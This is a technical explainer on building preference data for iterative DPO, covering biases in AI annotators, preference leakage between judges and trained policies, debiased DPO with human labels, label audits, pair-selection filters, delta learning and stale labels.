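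The simplest remedy for a formatting bias is to strip the markdown from both completions before labelling. The policy then gets no guidance about when a list or table would help, so the developer may need separate labels for that. Better prompting may also help. When Soumik prompted models to reason step by step and score answers on five criteria, and presented the answers in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points. Gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not significant, and higher agreement doesn't show that the formatting bias shrank.

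### The annotator's own and related text

A model that scores its own answers higher than other models' answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten models gave to their own and to other models' text. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored their own text higher, by 1.09 and 0.86 points respectively, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for answer quality by subtracting a "gold" score, a consensus of several strong models, from the score a judge gives its own text.

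Question difficulty can also be mistaken for self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell that it is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as bias. With this correction, 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained across 37,448 comparisons.

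The remaining self-preference varied widely between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being better, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Larger models tended to have more genuine self-preference, which matters because developers choose them as annotators.

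The bias also extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge each other's answers, never their own, in 9,312 comparisons. To separate bias from quality, they kept the answering family fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average with the other three. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Each family therefore scored 7.6 points higher with its own judge. Simply comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others would have made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better.

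The average lift was 6.7 points. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs. However, the two human annotators had agreed on only 266 of 400, so they could have missed small quality differences. In the Guardian experiment, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b judged some of its own summaries and did not favour them overall more than the other judges did.

In iterative DPO, the annotator can favour the completion that sounds more like its own writing, even though the same policy wrote both. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge and found that tokens in answers from the judge's own model family were about twice as probable, on average, as those in other answers. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. A developer who can read the annotator's token probabilities could test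 for this bias by computing the average log-probability of each completion and checking whether the annotator chooses the more predictable one more often than people do.

### Circular evaluation

These preferences can also make a trained policy look better than it is. If GPT-4o labels the training pairs and then grades the result, the policy gets credit for learning GPT-4o's preferences, even those people don't share. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B with GPT-4o's help and another with Gemini 1.5 Flash's, then had both models grade both copies. To get their leakage score, they calculated the percentage by which each copy's win rate with the judge that helped train it exceeded its average win rate across both judges, then averaged the two percentages.

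The score was 23.6% when the policies learned directly from answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini. It was 5.2% with DPO, where the two models only labelled pairs of the policy's own completions. For policies that win about half their comparisons, a score of 5.2% means a win rate of roughly 52.6% with the related judge and 47.4% with the other. This effect is modest but as large as many of the improvements that developers report. The result comes from a single pair of annotators and one round of training.

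Changing to another model from the same company may not be enough to prevent leakage. For policies trained on written answers, average leakage was still 8.9% with a judge from the same model series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% with one from an older series. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, leakage was close to zero from the start. This could mean that neither model had much influence on the policy's style, or that both favour similar answers, in which case Llama would be no better than GPT-4o at detecting the problem.

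Style accounts for part of the leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues used a small model to rewrite the answers before grading. Leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite changed the style, and to 9.8% when it changed the formatting. The judges were no better than about chance at recognising answers from their own students, so asking a judge to identify the author won't reveal the bias.

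In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a dialogue policy with DPO on labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 and compared its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With Haiku as the grader, training raised the win rate by 13.4 points, from 51.1% to 64.5%. With GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, the win rate rose by 6.4 points, from 52.5% to 58.9%. On summaries, the two gains were much closer, at about 32 and 28 points. Roughly half of the dialogue gain measured with Haiku may therefore reflect preferences specific to Haiku, although only human evaluators could establish which grader was closer to human judgement.

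A developer should at least use a grader from a different family to choose between checkpoints and evaluate the final result, and have people compare the old and new policies on a few hundred prompts. Human labels can also correct the grader. In tests on human-labelled comparisons, Li, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's rate of errors favouring a model trained on its outputs was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of errors favouring the other model. Calibrating GPT-4 on a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, the gap was 18.3 points.

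### Why adding human labels to the pile is not enough

The obvious way to use human labels in training is to combine them with the AI labels, as Lee and colleagues did in the summary experiment mentioned earlier. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and the two policies were about equally good in a direct comparison.

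The human dataset in this experiment already had about 92,000 comparisons, so AI labels had little left to add, and the result may not apply to other mixtures. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and refining the policy with human labels afterwards, but they tested neither. Pooling corrects little of an AI annotator's bias when human labels are scarce. If 20% of the labels come from people and 80% from an annotator that favours length, about 80% of the push towards longer answers remains.

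### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues use the human labels to estimate how far the AI labels distort the loss, and then subtract the distortion. The method needs *N* pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of *n* pairs with human labels. It has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on the *N* pairs, using the AI labels.
2. Have the annotator label the *n* human-labelled pairs too, so that each has both labels.
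3. For each of these pairs, compute the loss with the AI label and subtract the loss with the human label. The weighted average of these differences is the estimated distortion.
4. Subtract the estimated distortion from the loss in step 1, and train on the result.

In symbols, with ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair, ẑ for the AI label and *z* for the human label:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both labels}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

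When the two labels agree, the difference is zero and the pair has no effect on the correction. Suppose they disagree on the tablecloth pair from earlier, with the annotator preferring hot water and the person preferring the freezer. The loss was 0.85 with the wrong label and 0.55 with the right one, so the correction is 0.30. When the labels disagree, the correction always equals the margin *m* between the two completions, because −log σ(−*m*) + log σ(*m*) = *m*. Subtracting the correction from the loss rewards the policy for widening the margin in the direction the person chose. If the double-labelled pairs are a random sample of the AI-labelled ones, the AI terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels would have given.

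With few human labels, the formula also risks overfitting. The ordinary loss levels off once the policy orders a pair correctly, but the correction keeps growing with the margin, so a flexible policy could keep lowering its loss just by widening the margins on the human-labelled pairs. The theoretical guarantees assume bounded rewards, which rules this out, but in practice a developer would need to watch the margins and stop training early.

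The weight *w* is for human-labelled pairs whose completions came from somewhere else, such as a public dataset:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here π_AI is the model that wrote the AI-labelled completions, and π_Hum is the source of the human-labelled ones. If each completion in a pair is twice as likely under π_AI as under π_Hum, the pair counts four times. These probabilities are often unknown, so Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart and derived the weights from its predictions. A developer can avoid this step by having people label a random sample of the current policy's completions, which makes every weight 1. But the policy changes each round, so an old sample would need reweighting.

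The number of human labels needed depends on how often the annotator disagrees with humans. In the theoretical error bound, the human sample's contribution depends on the disagreement rate divided by *n*, the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate helps as much as doubling *n*.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on three biases they deliberately built into small annotators. A sentiment model supplied the "human" labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue, so no people labelled anything for these tests. By default, 20% of the pairs had these trusted labels.

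| Task and built-in bias | Grader | DPO on pooled labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, order | Sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, length | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, length | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, own style | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, own style | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

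The film review figures are win rates against the SFT model, and the others are win rates against answers in the datasets. Debiased DPO did better than pooling in every row, closing about half the gap to fully trusted labels on film reviews and roughly 30% to 40% elsewhere. The gains on dialogue are within or only slightly above each figure's margin of error of about 1.9 points, which doesn't account for variation between training runs.

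On summaries, the measured gains depended heavily on the grader. When only 5% of about 14,800 pairs had trusted labels, the method still helped, by 2.4 points with Haiku as the grader but only 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna. When 30% had trusted labels, the gains were 3.8 and 1.9 points. The reweighting added about half a point, which could be chance. A related method, which estimates preference probabilities without a reward model, raised the summary win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as the grader but lowered it slightly with GPT-6 Luna.

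These results support using the method to move a policy towards a trusted source of labels. They don't show how well it works with human annotators, who disagree with each other much more than repeated calls to one model do, or with natural biases that are weaker and more mixed than the artificial ones.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Another option is to have people label the pairs that the annotator is most likely to get wrong. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed a router that assigns pairs to human or AI labelling, trained on a dataset in which every pair had both kinds of label. It predicts how well a reward model would perform with different ways of dividing the pairs and chooses the best one. They found that a mixture did better than either kind of label alone, and that human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.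 This contrasts with Lee and colleagues' result, probably because the router chooses which label to use for each pair instead of pooling all the labels.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, don't need pairs with both labels at the start. An AI annotator labels every pair, and they train a reward model on the result. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was trained on:

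- At the top, the reward model strongly agrees, and the AI label stays.
- Towards the bottom, it finds little difference or mildly disagrees, and a person labels the pair.
- At the very bottom, it strongly disagrees, and the system flips the label automatically.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues retrain the reward model on the corrected labels and repeat the process. On public summary and dialogue datasets, they report matching the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

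Selecting pairs this way finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data, but it may miss a consistent bias. If the annotator always favours longer completions, the reward model will learn the same bias, and its scores will agree strongly with those labels. The pairs will stay at the top of the ranking, where people check fewer than 0.1% of them. A developer therefore needs some randomly chosen pairs as well. Debiased DPO also needs a random sample, because using the difficult pairs instead would exaggerate how often the annotator is wrong.

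Human labels can also improve the AI labels before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI annotators nearly the same guidelines as its human ones, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set of labelled pairs. This may help an annotator that has misunderstood the task, but it may not remove a preference for length or markdown.

### Auditing the labels

For a basic audit, the developer draws 300 pairs at random from those that will be used in training, and people label them without seeing the AI's choices. Suppose the labels agree on 222 pairs, or 74%. The 95% margin of error is:

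$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{300}} \approx 0.05$$

The true agreement rate is therefore probably between 69% and 79%. Halving this 5-point margin would take 1,200 pairs. Results for part of the sample are much less certain. If 60 of the 300 pairs are about code, the margin for code is about 11 points.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that judging annotators by accuracy alone can hide their individual biases. One of its four judges, a Skywork reward model, lacked the length bias of the other three. The 78 completion pairs in the audit on which the annotator and the person disagreed are more informative about such biases than accuracy is. If length played no part, the annotator would have chosen the longer completion in about 39 of them. Anything above 47 would be unlikely by chance, and 55 would be strong evidence that the annotator favours length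 more than people do. The developer can repeat the count for markdown or for how predictable a completion is to the annotator, though if it runs several such tests, one may look significant by chance.

A weaker bias could easily go unnoticed. If the annotator chose the longer completion in 57% of disagreements, the expected count would be about 44, which is within the normal range. The audit also can't detect a bias that people share with the annotator, so it needs expert labels or questions with known answers wherever correctness matters.

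Rare errors are the hardest to find. If the annotator makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of pairs, a random sample of 300 will contain about three on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. A developer worried about medical advice or unsafe instructions should deliberately collect pairs on those topics and audit them separately.

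## Filtering the labelled completions into training pairs

Labelling produces a large set of scored completions, but only some are used for training. A script drops the unusable ones, and the developer may then remove pairs whose labels look unreliable. This second step also removes some correct labels, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which pairs are worth keeping.

### From prompts to pairs

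Suppose a developer samples four completions for each of 12,000 prompts and pairs the best with the worst. The figures in this table are invented:

| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Completions sampled | 48,000 | – |
| Completions with a readable score | 47,600 | 400 outputs in the wrong format |
| Pairs with two different scores | 10,000 | 2,000 prompts whose completions all tied |
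| Pairs retained after filtering | 5,000 | 5,000 pairs with a narrow score gap |

The script has to treat an unreadable score as missing. If it records a zero instead, the completion ranks last for its prompt, and DPO may train the policy away from a good answer.

The filter here keeps 5,000 of the 10,000 candidate pairs, so the retention rate is 50%. The rate would be 42% if counted from the prompts, and 7% if counted from all six pairs that each prompt's four completions can form. Published rates are hard to compare because they are also counted from different totals. *P²-DPO* (2026) describes thresholds set to keep about 95% of 5,733 pairs. Yang and colleagues sampled eight completions per prompt, chose one of the 28 possible pairs and then dropped half of the prompts. Their retention rate is 50% if counted from the prompts, but less than 2% if counted from the possible pairs.

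### Retention rate, pair accuracy and score gap

When a paper describes its preference data as "high quality", the phrase may refer to any of three measures. The retention rate is the share of data left after filtering. Pair accuracy is how often trusted human judgement would confirm the order of a retained pair. The score gap is the difference between the annotator's scores for the two completions. Only pair accuracy measures whether the labels are right, but it requires human labels. Developers can calculate the score gap from the scores they already have, so they usually filter on that and hope that a larger gap means higher accuracy.

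In the invented example, suppose half of the 10,000 pairs have wide gaps and 88% of those are in the right order. The other half have narrow gaps, and 60% of those are in the right order.

| Pairs | Right | Wrong | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 wide | 4,400 | 600 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 5,000 narrow | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| All 10,000 | 7,400 | 2,600 | 2.8 to 1 |

Keeping only the wide pairs raises the ratio of correct to wrong labels from 2.8:1 to 7.3:1, but it halves the data, discarding 3,000 correct labels to remove 2,000 wrong ones.

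Whether dropping the narrow pairs helps depends on how accurate their labels are. If errors are random and every pair is equally informative, the number of perfect labels a set is worth equals its size times (share right − share wrong)². All 10,000 pairs are then worth about 2,300 perfect labels (10,000 × 0.48²), and the 5,000 wide pairs are worth about 2,900 (5,000 × 0.76²), so the filter helps, and it also halves training time. But if 70% of the narrow pairs were labelled correctly instead of 60%, the full set would be worth about 3,400 and filtering would do harm. The break-even point is about 66%.

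A developer can tell which side of that line a dataset is on by splitting the human audit by score gap. With 300 pairs in each half, the margin of error is four to six percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 88% from 60% but not 68% from 63%.

### Thirty models and nine ways to choose a pair

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing pairs on the UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each wrote a completion. The models had between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. Some rules take no account of quality, and others require the annotator to score many completions. The rest use a small reward model to choose two completions for scoring, so the annotator reads only those two.

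This reward model has 20 output heads on top of a frozen language model. The average of the heads' outputs is the predicted score, and their spread indicates how uncertain that prediction is. After each batch of 64 prompts, the researchers retrained the heads on all the labels collected so far.

The table shows the average scores, out of five, of the chosen and rejected completions, and the average gain on four benchmarks after DPO on an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 0.506 on these benchmarks before DPO.

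| Rule | The two completions it pairs | Completions to annotate | Chosen | Rejected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random ones, and one of the other three | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3-32B's and Qwen3-0.6B's | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 |
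| InfoMax | The two whose order is most uncertain | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 |
| DTS | Two that are probably among the best | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliable winner and its closest rival | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | One probably among the best, one probably among the worst | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the widest plausible gap | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 |

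Melikidze and colleagues designed the last two rules. DRTS draws a random value for each completion from its uncertainty range and picks the completion with the highest value, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. A completion with an uncertain score is therefore sometimes picked, and its label improves the next round of predictions.

The four rules with the widest gaps had the four largest gains. DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option with few comparisons. They found excellent completions but paired them with other excellent completions, and the policy learned less from these pairs than from random ones.

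Choosing pairs well also reduced the number of labels needed. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. For 10,000 prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB require scores for 20,000 completions, while best-against-worst requires scores for 300,000. The 30 models still have to generate all 300,000 completions under any of these rules.

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference between the rules. Without it, best-against-worst gained 0.052, random pairs 0.036 and DRTS 0.083. Best-against-worst was no better than random on school maths (+0.022 against +0.024) and slightly lowered the score for following precise instructions. Most of its remaining advantage came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

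The result also depends on the loss. With SimPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and best-against-worst pairs gained 0.148. With IPO, the DTS pairs gained 0.128, almost six times as much as with DPO. A developer who changes the loss therefore needs to test the filter again.

These results don't show why wide gaps help DPO. A wide gap probably means a more accurate label, but it also means a bigger contrast to learn from, and the experiment changed both at once. The gain also depended on the mixture of models. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to the 15 largest models, the gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest, the gain was 0.090, so a developer could generate a third as many completions and keep most of the benefit.

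### Delta learning

The DeltaQwen rule needs no annotator. It comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that a policy can learn from the difference between two completions even when both are worse than what it already writes.

A toy experiment shows the effect. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the model copied what it saw. DPO on pairs where a three-heading answer beat a two-heading one raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and did so far beyond anything in the data. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs where both answers had three headings barely changed it.

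Geng and colleagues then applied this to general quality. Tülu 3 is an openly documented model whose preference data came from strong models, with GPT-4o as the annotator. Geng and colleagues kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced the pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen completion, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the SFT model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the SFT model before this training.

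Model size was a fairly accurate label. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's completion in 80.5% of the same pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the other fifth of the labels brought no overall improvement.

To explain why this can work, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler case, a linear classifier learning from two weak teachers. Training pushes the classifier towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers points towards the correct classifier even if both are poor, and their mistakes do serious harm only when they line up with mistakes the classifier already makes. Unrelated mistakes rarely line up when there are many dimensions. But language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes, so the proof applies to them less strongly than it first appears.

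Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 sizes and scored the completions with GPT-4o. Benchmark results improved as the average score gap within pairs widened to about 0.55 points out of five, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made the policy worse than it was before DPO. Both completions in these pairs were much better than the policy's own and became less likely during training, so the policy may have been unlearning good behaviour. This could also explain why DRTS did badly with only the largest models.

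A chosen completion can also be too weak. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 11.4 points below the policy, and pairing its completions with those of the 0.5B model raised the policy's average by only 2.1 points, less than the gap between the two Qwen models would predict. In the comparison of annotators, a reward model trained on pairs from two fixed Qwen models also performed poorly, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

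The version most relevant to an iterative pipeline uses the policy's own completion as the chosen one and a completion from a smaller model in the same family as the rejected one. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 63.9 to 64.3 with these pairs, and fell to 63.2 when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. The gain is small, but the pairs cost almost nothing and could supplement annotated ones.

### Choosing among one policy's completions

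Completions from a single policy vary less than those from 30 models, so the developer has to sample more of them to find a wide gap. With more samples, pairing the highest- and lowest-reward completions becomes riskier. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes sampling 200 completions per prompt and comparing ways to pair them. The best pairs usually had one completion about two standard deviations above the prompt's mean reward and one about two below. If the mean were 6 and the standard deviation 1, their rewards would be near 8 and 4.

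A Llama 3 8B policy trained on such pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher than with the usual best-against-worst selection. Pairs with small gaps did poorly. One likely reason to avoid the highest-scoring of 200 completions is that the reward model has often overrated it, as in the earlier calculation with 30.

Developers have not agreed on an upper limit for the gap. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images, describes a filter that drops pairs with very small gaps and pairs in which both completions are poor, but keeps those with the widest gaps because they are still informative. The *P²-DPO* filter drops pairs at both extremes of a different quantity, the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to the two completions. Calculating this difference requires no annotator, but it doesn't show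 which completion is better.

When problems have known answers, the filter can use correctness instead of a score gap. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem in a maths training set and built pairs in four ways. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks after one round of DPO on Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 56.7 beforehand.

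| How they made the pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| A random correct solution over a random wrong one | 63.0 |
| Highest over lowest, by a reward model that scores the whole solution | 62.2 |
| Highest over lowest, by a reward model that scores each step | 62.8 |
| The same, plus wrong solutions that had scored highly | 64.0 |

Checking the final answer worked about as well as either reward model. The fourth method combines the answer check with reward model scores. For example, if five of the eight solutions are correct, the script takes the five with the highest scores and pairs any wrong solution among them, as the rejected completion, with the best correct one. The reward model scores these wrong solutions too highly, and rejecting them makes the policy less likely to write more like them. An ordinary score-gap filter might mark them as chosen instead.

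None of the four methods did much for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 25.4 to 26.5 at best.

### Selecting by DPO's implicit margin

A score gap comes from the annotator. A second measure, the margin inside the DPO loss, is how much more strongly a trained policy prefers the chosen completion than its reference model does. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calls this the implicit reward margin. It was 0.3 in the tablecloth example.

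The case for keeping small margins comes from the way DPO weights its updates, since a pair with a large positive margin barely changes the policy. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, therefore ranked pairs by the margins of an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 model and kept the 10% with the smallest. They trained a different 8-billion-parameter policy on those pairs and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge:

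| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-margin 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork preferences | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

A selected tenth of the data matched or beat the full set every time. Most of that is not due to the selection, since random tenths came within about 1.3 points of the full set, and on the Skywork data a random tenth beat it. Selection added 0.9 to 1.3 points over random choice.

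The ranking also has a problem. Qi and colleagues sort by the signed margin, which puts pairs with negative margins first. In these pairs, the existing model prefers the rejected completion. Qi and colleagues dismiss such pairs as undesirable, but their rule selects them. Some are hard cases that the model gets wrong, and others are labelling errors. The label-correction method from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, described in the previous section, would automatically flip the most extreme of these negative-margin pairs.

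Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, recommend the opposite, keeping the pairs with the largest margins. They argue that noisy labels shrink what the model learns towards zero, and that wide margins compensate because noise is less likely to have reversed them. Their method first trains a small model with DPO on a small random part of the data. It then converts that model's margin and an external reward model's score gap into probabilities that the label is right, and combines them:

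$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both sources give a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 0.94. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, it is 0.69, so the pair ranks lower. On UltraFeedback, training on the top 10% of pairs gave AlpacaEval 2 results three to eight points better than training on the full dataset, across several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In iterative DPO, training on only a quarter of each round's new pairs improved results by about three points.

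Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pairs with small margins worked best over three rounds of iterative DPO. Policies trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse, while those trained on the smallest-margin pairs kept improving. Choosing the largest margins hurt performance. The policy's own preference matched the label in only 54–55% of small-margin pairs, compared with 61–63% of large-margin pairs, so the policy had more to learn from the small-margin pairs.

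But in that experiment the same reward model labelled the pairs and graded the results, so the labels could not be wrong, even for close pairs. With a real annotator, pairs that are hard for the policy are often hard to label too. This probably explains much of the conflict, because small-margin pairs are valuable when the labels are accurate but riskier than large-margin pairs when the labels are noisy.

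Developers can also combine the two measures. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and external score gaps, so many pairs have a wide score gap and a small implicit margin. In these pairs, the annotator clearly prefers one completion, but the policy has not yet learned that preference. They look like the best candidates for training, although none of these experiments tested the combination directly. Pairs with a narrow score gap and a strongly negative margin are the most likely to be mislabelled, so the developer should drop them or have a person check them.

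### Curating with human-verified examples

All of these rules use a model to judge the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports how much a filter improves when people verify some of the data. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million (65%), and used those to train reward models rather than policies.

In the first stage, people verified a set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, chosen because they resembled those the current reward model had got wrong. After eight rounds, the collection had about a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining millions of pairs without human work. One check compared each label with the latest reward model's preference, and language models reconsidered the pairs where the two disagreed. Another check required both a separate reward model, trained only on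 human-verified pairs, and at least one other judge to agree with the label.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model overtook the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset. The 1.8% was an early point in the training run, not a selection of the best pairs, so the result doesn't mean that the rest of the data was worthless. The score kept rising as the developers added more curated data, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs instead gave no improvement over the small starting set.

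The developers also tested the parts of the first stage separately. Filtering with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering with human labels improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples recovered 0.9 points of the difference. Human labelling helped more when people had guidelines and tools. In another test, people with these added 3.2 points, while people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4.

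When the developers reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them to the 26 million, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversal can help when a pair fails a reliable check, because its labels may be the wrong way round. If a pair was discarded for a narrow gap, reversing its labels would only replace one guess with another.

### What a filter can remove by mistake

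Filtering often removes hard prompts first. With an answer key, a prompt yields a pair only if the policy solves it at least once and fails at least once. If the policy solves a problem with probability *q*, the chance of getting a pair from eight attempts is 1 − *q*⁸ − (1 − *q*)⁸. This is 99% at *q* = 0.5, but only 34% at *q* = 0.05 and 15% at *q* = 0.02. The problems the policy could learn most from are therefore mostly removed, along with the ones it has mastered. Sampling more attempts keeps more of the hard problems. With 32 attempts, the chance at *q* = 0.05 rises to 81%.

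A score-gap threshold can similarly remove whole subjects. Suppose the annotator uses the full scale for casual conversation but gives nearly all medical answers a 7 or an 8. A minimum gap of two points would remove nearly every medical pair, and the policy would get little guidance on medicine. Setting a separate threshold for each subject avoids this, for example by keeping the half of its pairs with the largest gaps. The labels in a subject with compressed scores may still be poor, so the human audit should cover them.

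The problem that is hardest to notice is a filter that amplifies the annotator's bias even though every label it keeps is correct. In another invented example, each pair has one longer completion, whose true quality relative to the shorter one is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2. The annotator adds one point to the longer completion's score, and the developer keeps pairs whose scores differ by at least two points.

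| True difference, longer minus shorter | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the annotator's scores | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Retained | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Both kinds of retained pair are in the right order, so an audit would find 100% pair accuracy. But the longer completion is chosen in every pair, because the filter removed all the cases where the shorter one was better. With an unbiased annotator's scores, the filter would have kept the −2 and +2 pairs, and the longer completion would have been chosen in half of them. The experiment with bold headings suggests that DPO on this dataset would train the model to write longer completions.

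A second annotator without the same bias can expose some of these cases. Deng and colleagues took the pairs with the largest score gaps under one strong reward model and rescored them with another of similar benchmark accuracy. Many of the pairs were ambiguous according to the second model's scores.

The developer can easily check the filter by counting how often the longer completion wins before and after filtering. If the share jumps, for example from 55% to 75%, the developer can balance the retained pairs by length or loosen the threshold. The filter should also beat a random sample of the same size, which Qi and colleagues' rule did by only about a point.

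## Training in rounds on fresh completions

The labels on a filtered set of pairs become less useful as training changes the policy that wrote the completions. Iterative DPO therefore samples new completions from the updated policy and labels them, typically for two to six rounds.

### Why labels go stale

A stale label can still be correct. In the tablecloth example, a policy that has stopped recommending hot water has little left to learn from the old pairs and needs pairs that cover its newer mistakes. The DPO loss gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, but a pair's weight falls to 0.05 once its margin reaches 3.

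Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset's completions can reduce their initial mismatch with the policy, but Guo and colleagues point out that the policy still drifts away from those completions during training. In their summarisation experiment, offline DPO improved until about step 3,500 and then its win rate dropped sharply, while online DPO kept improving.

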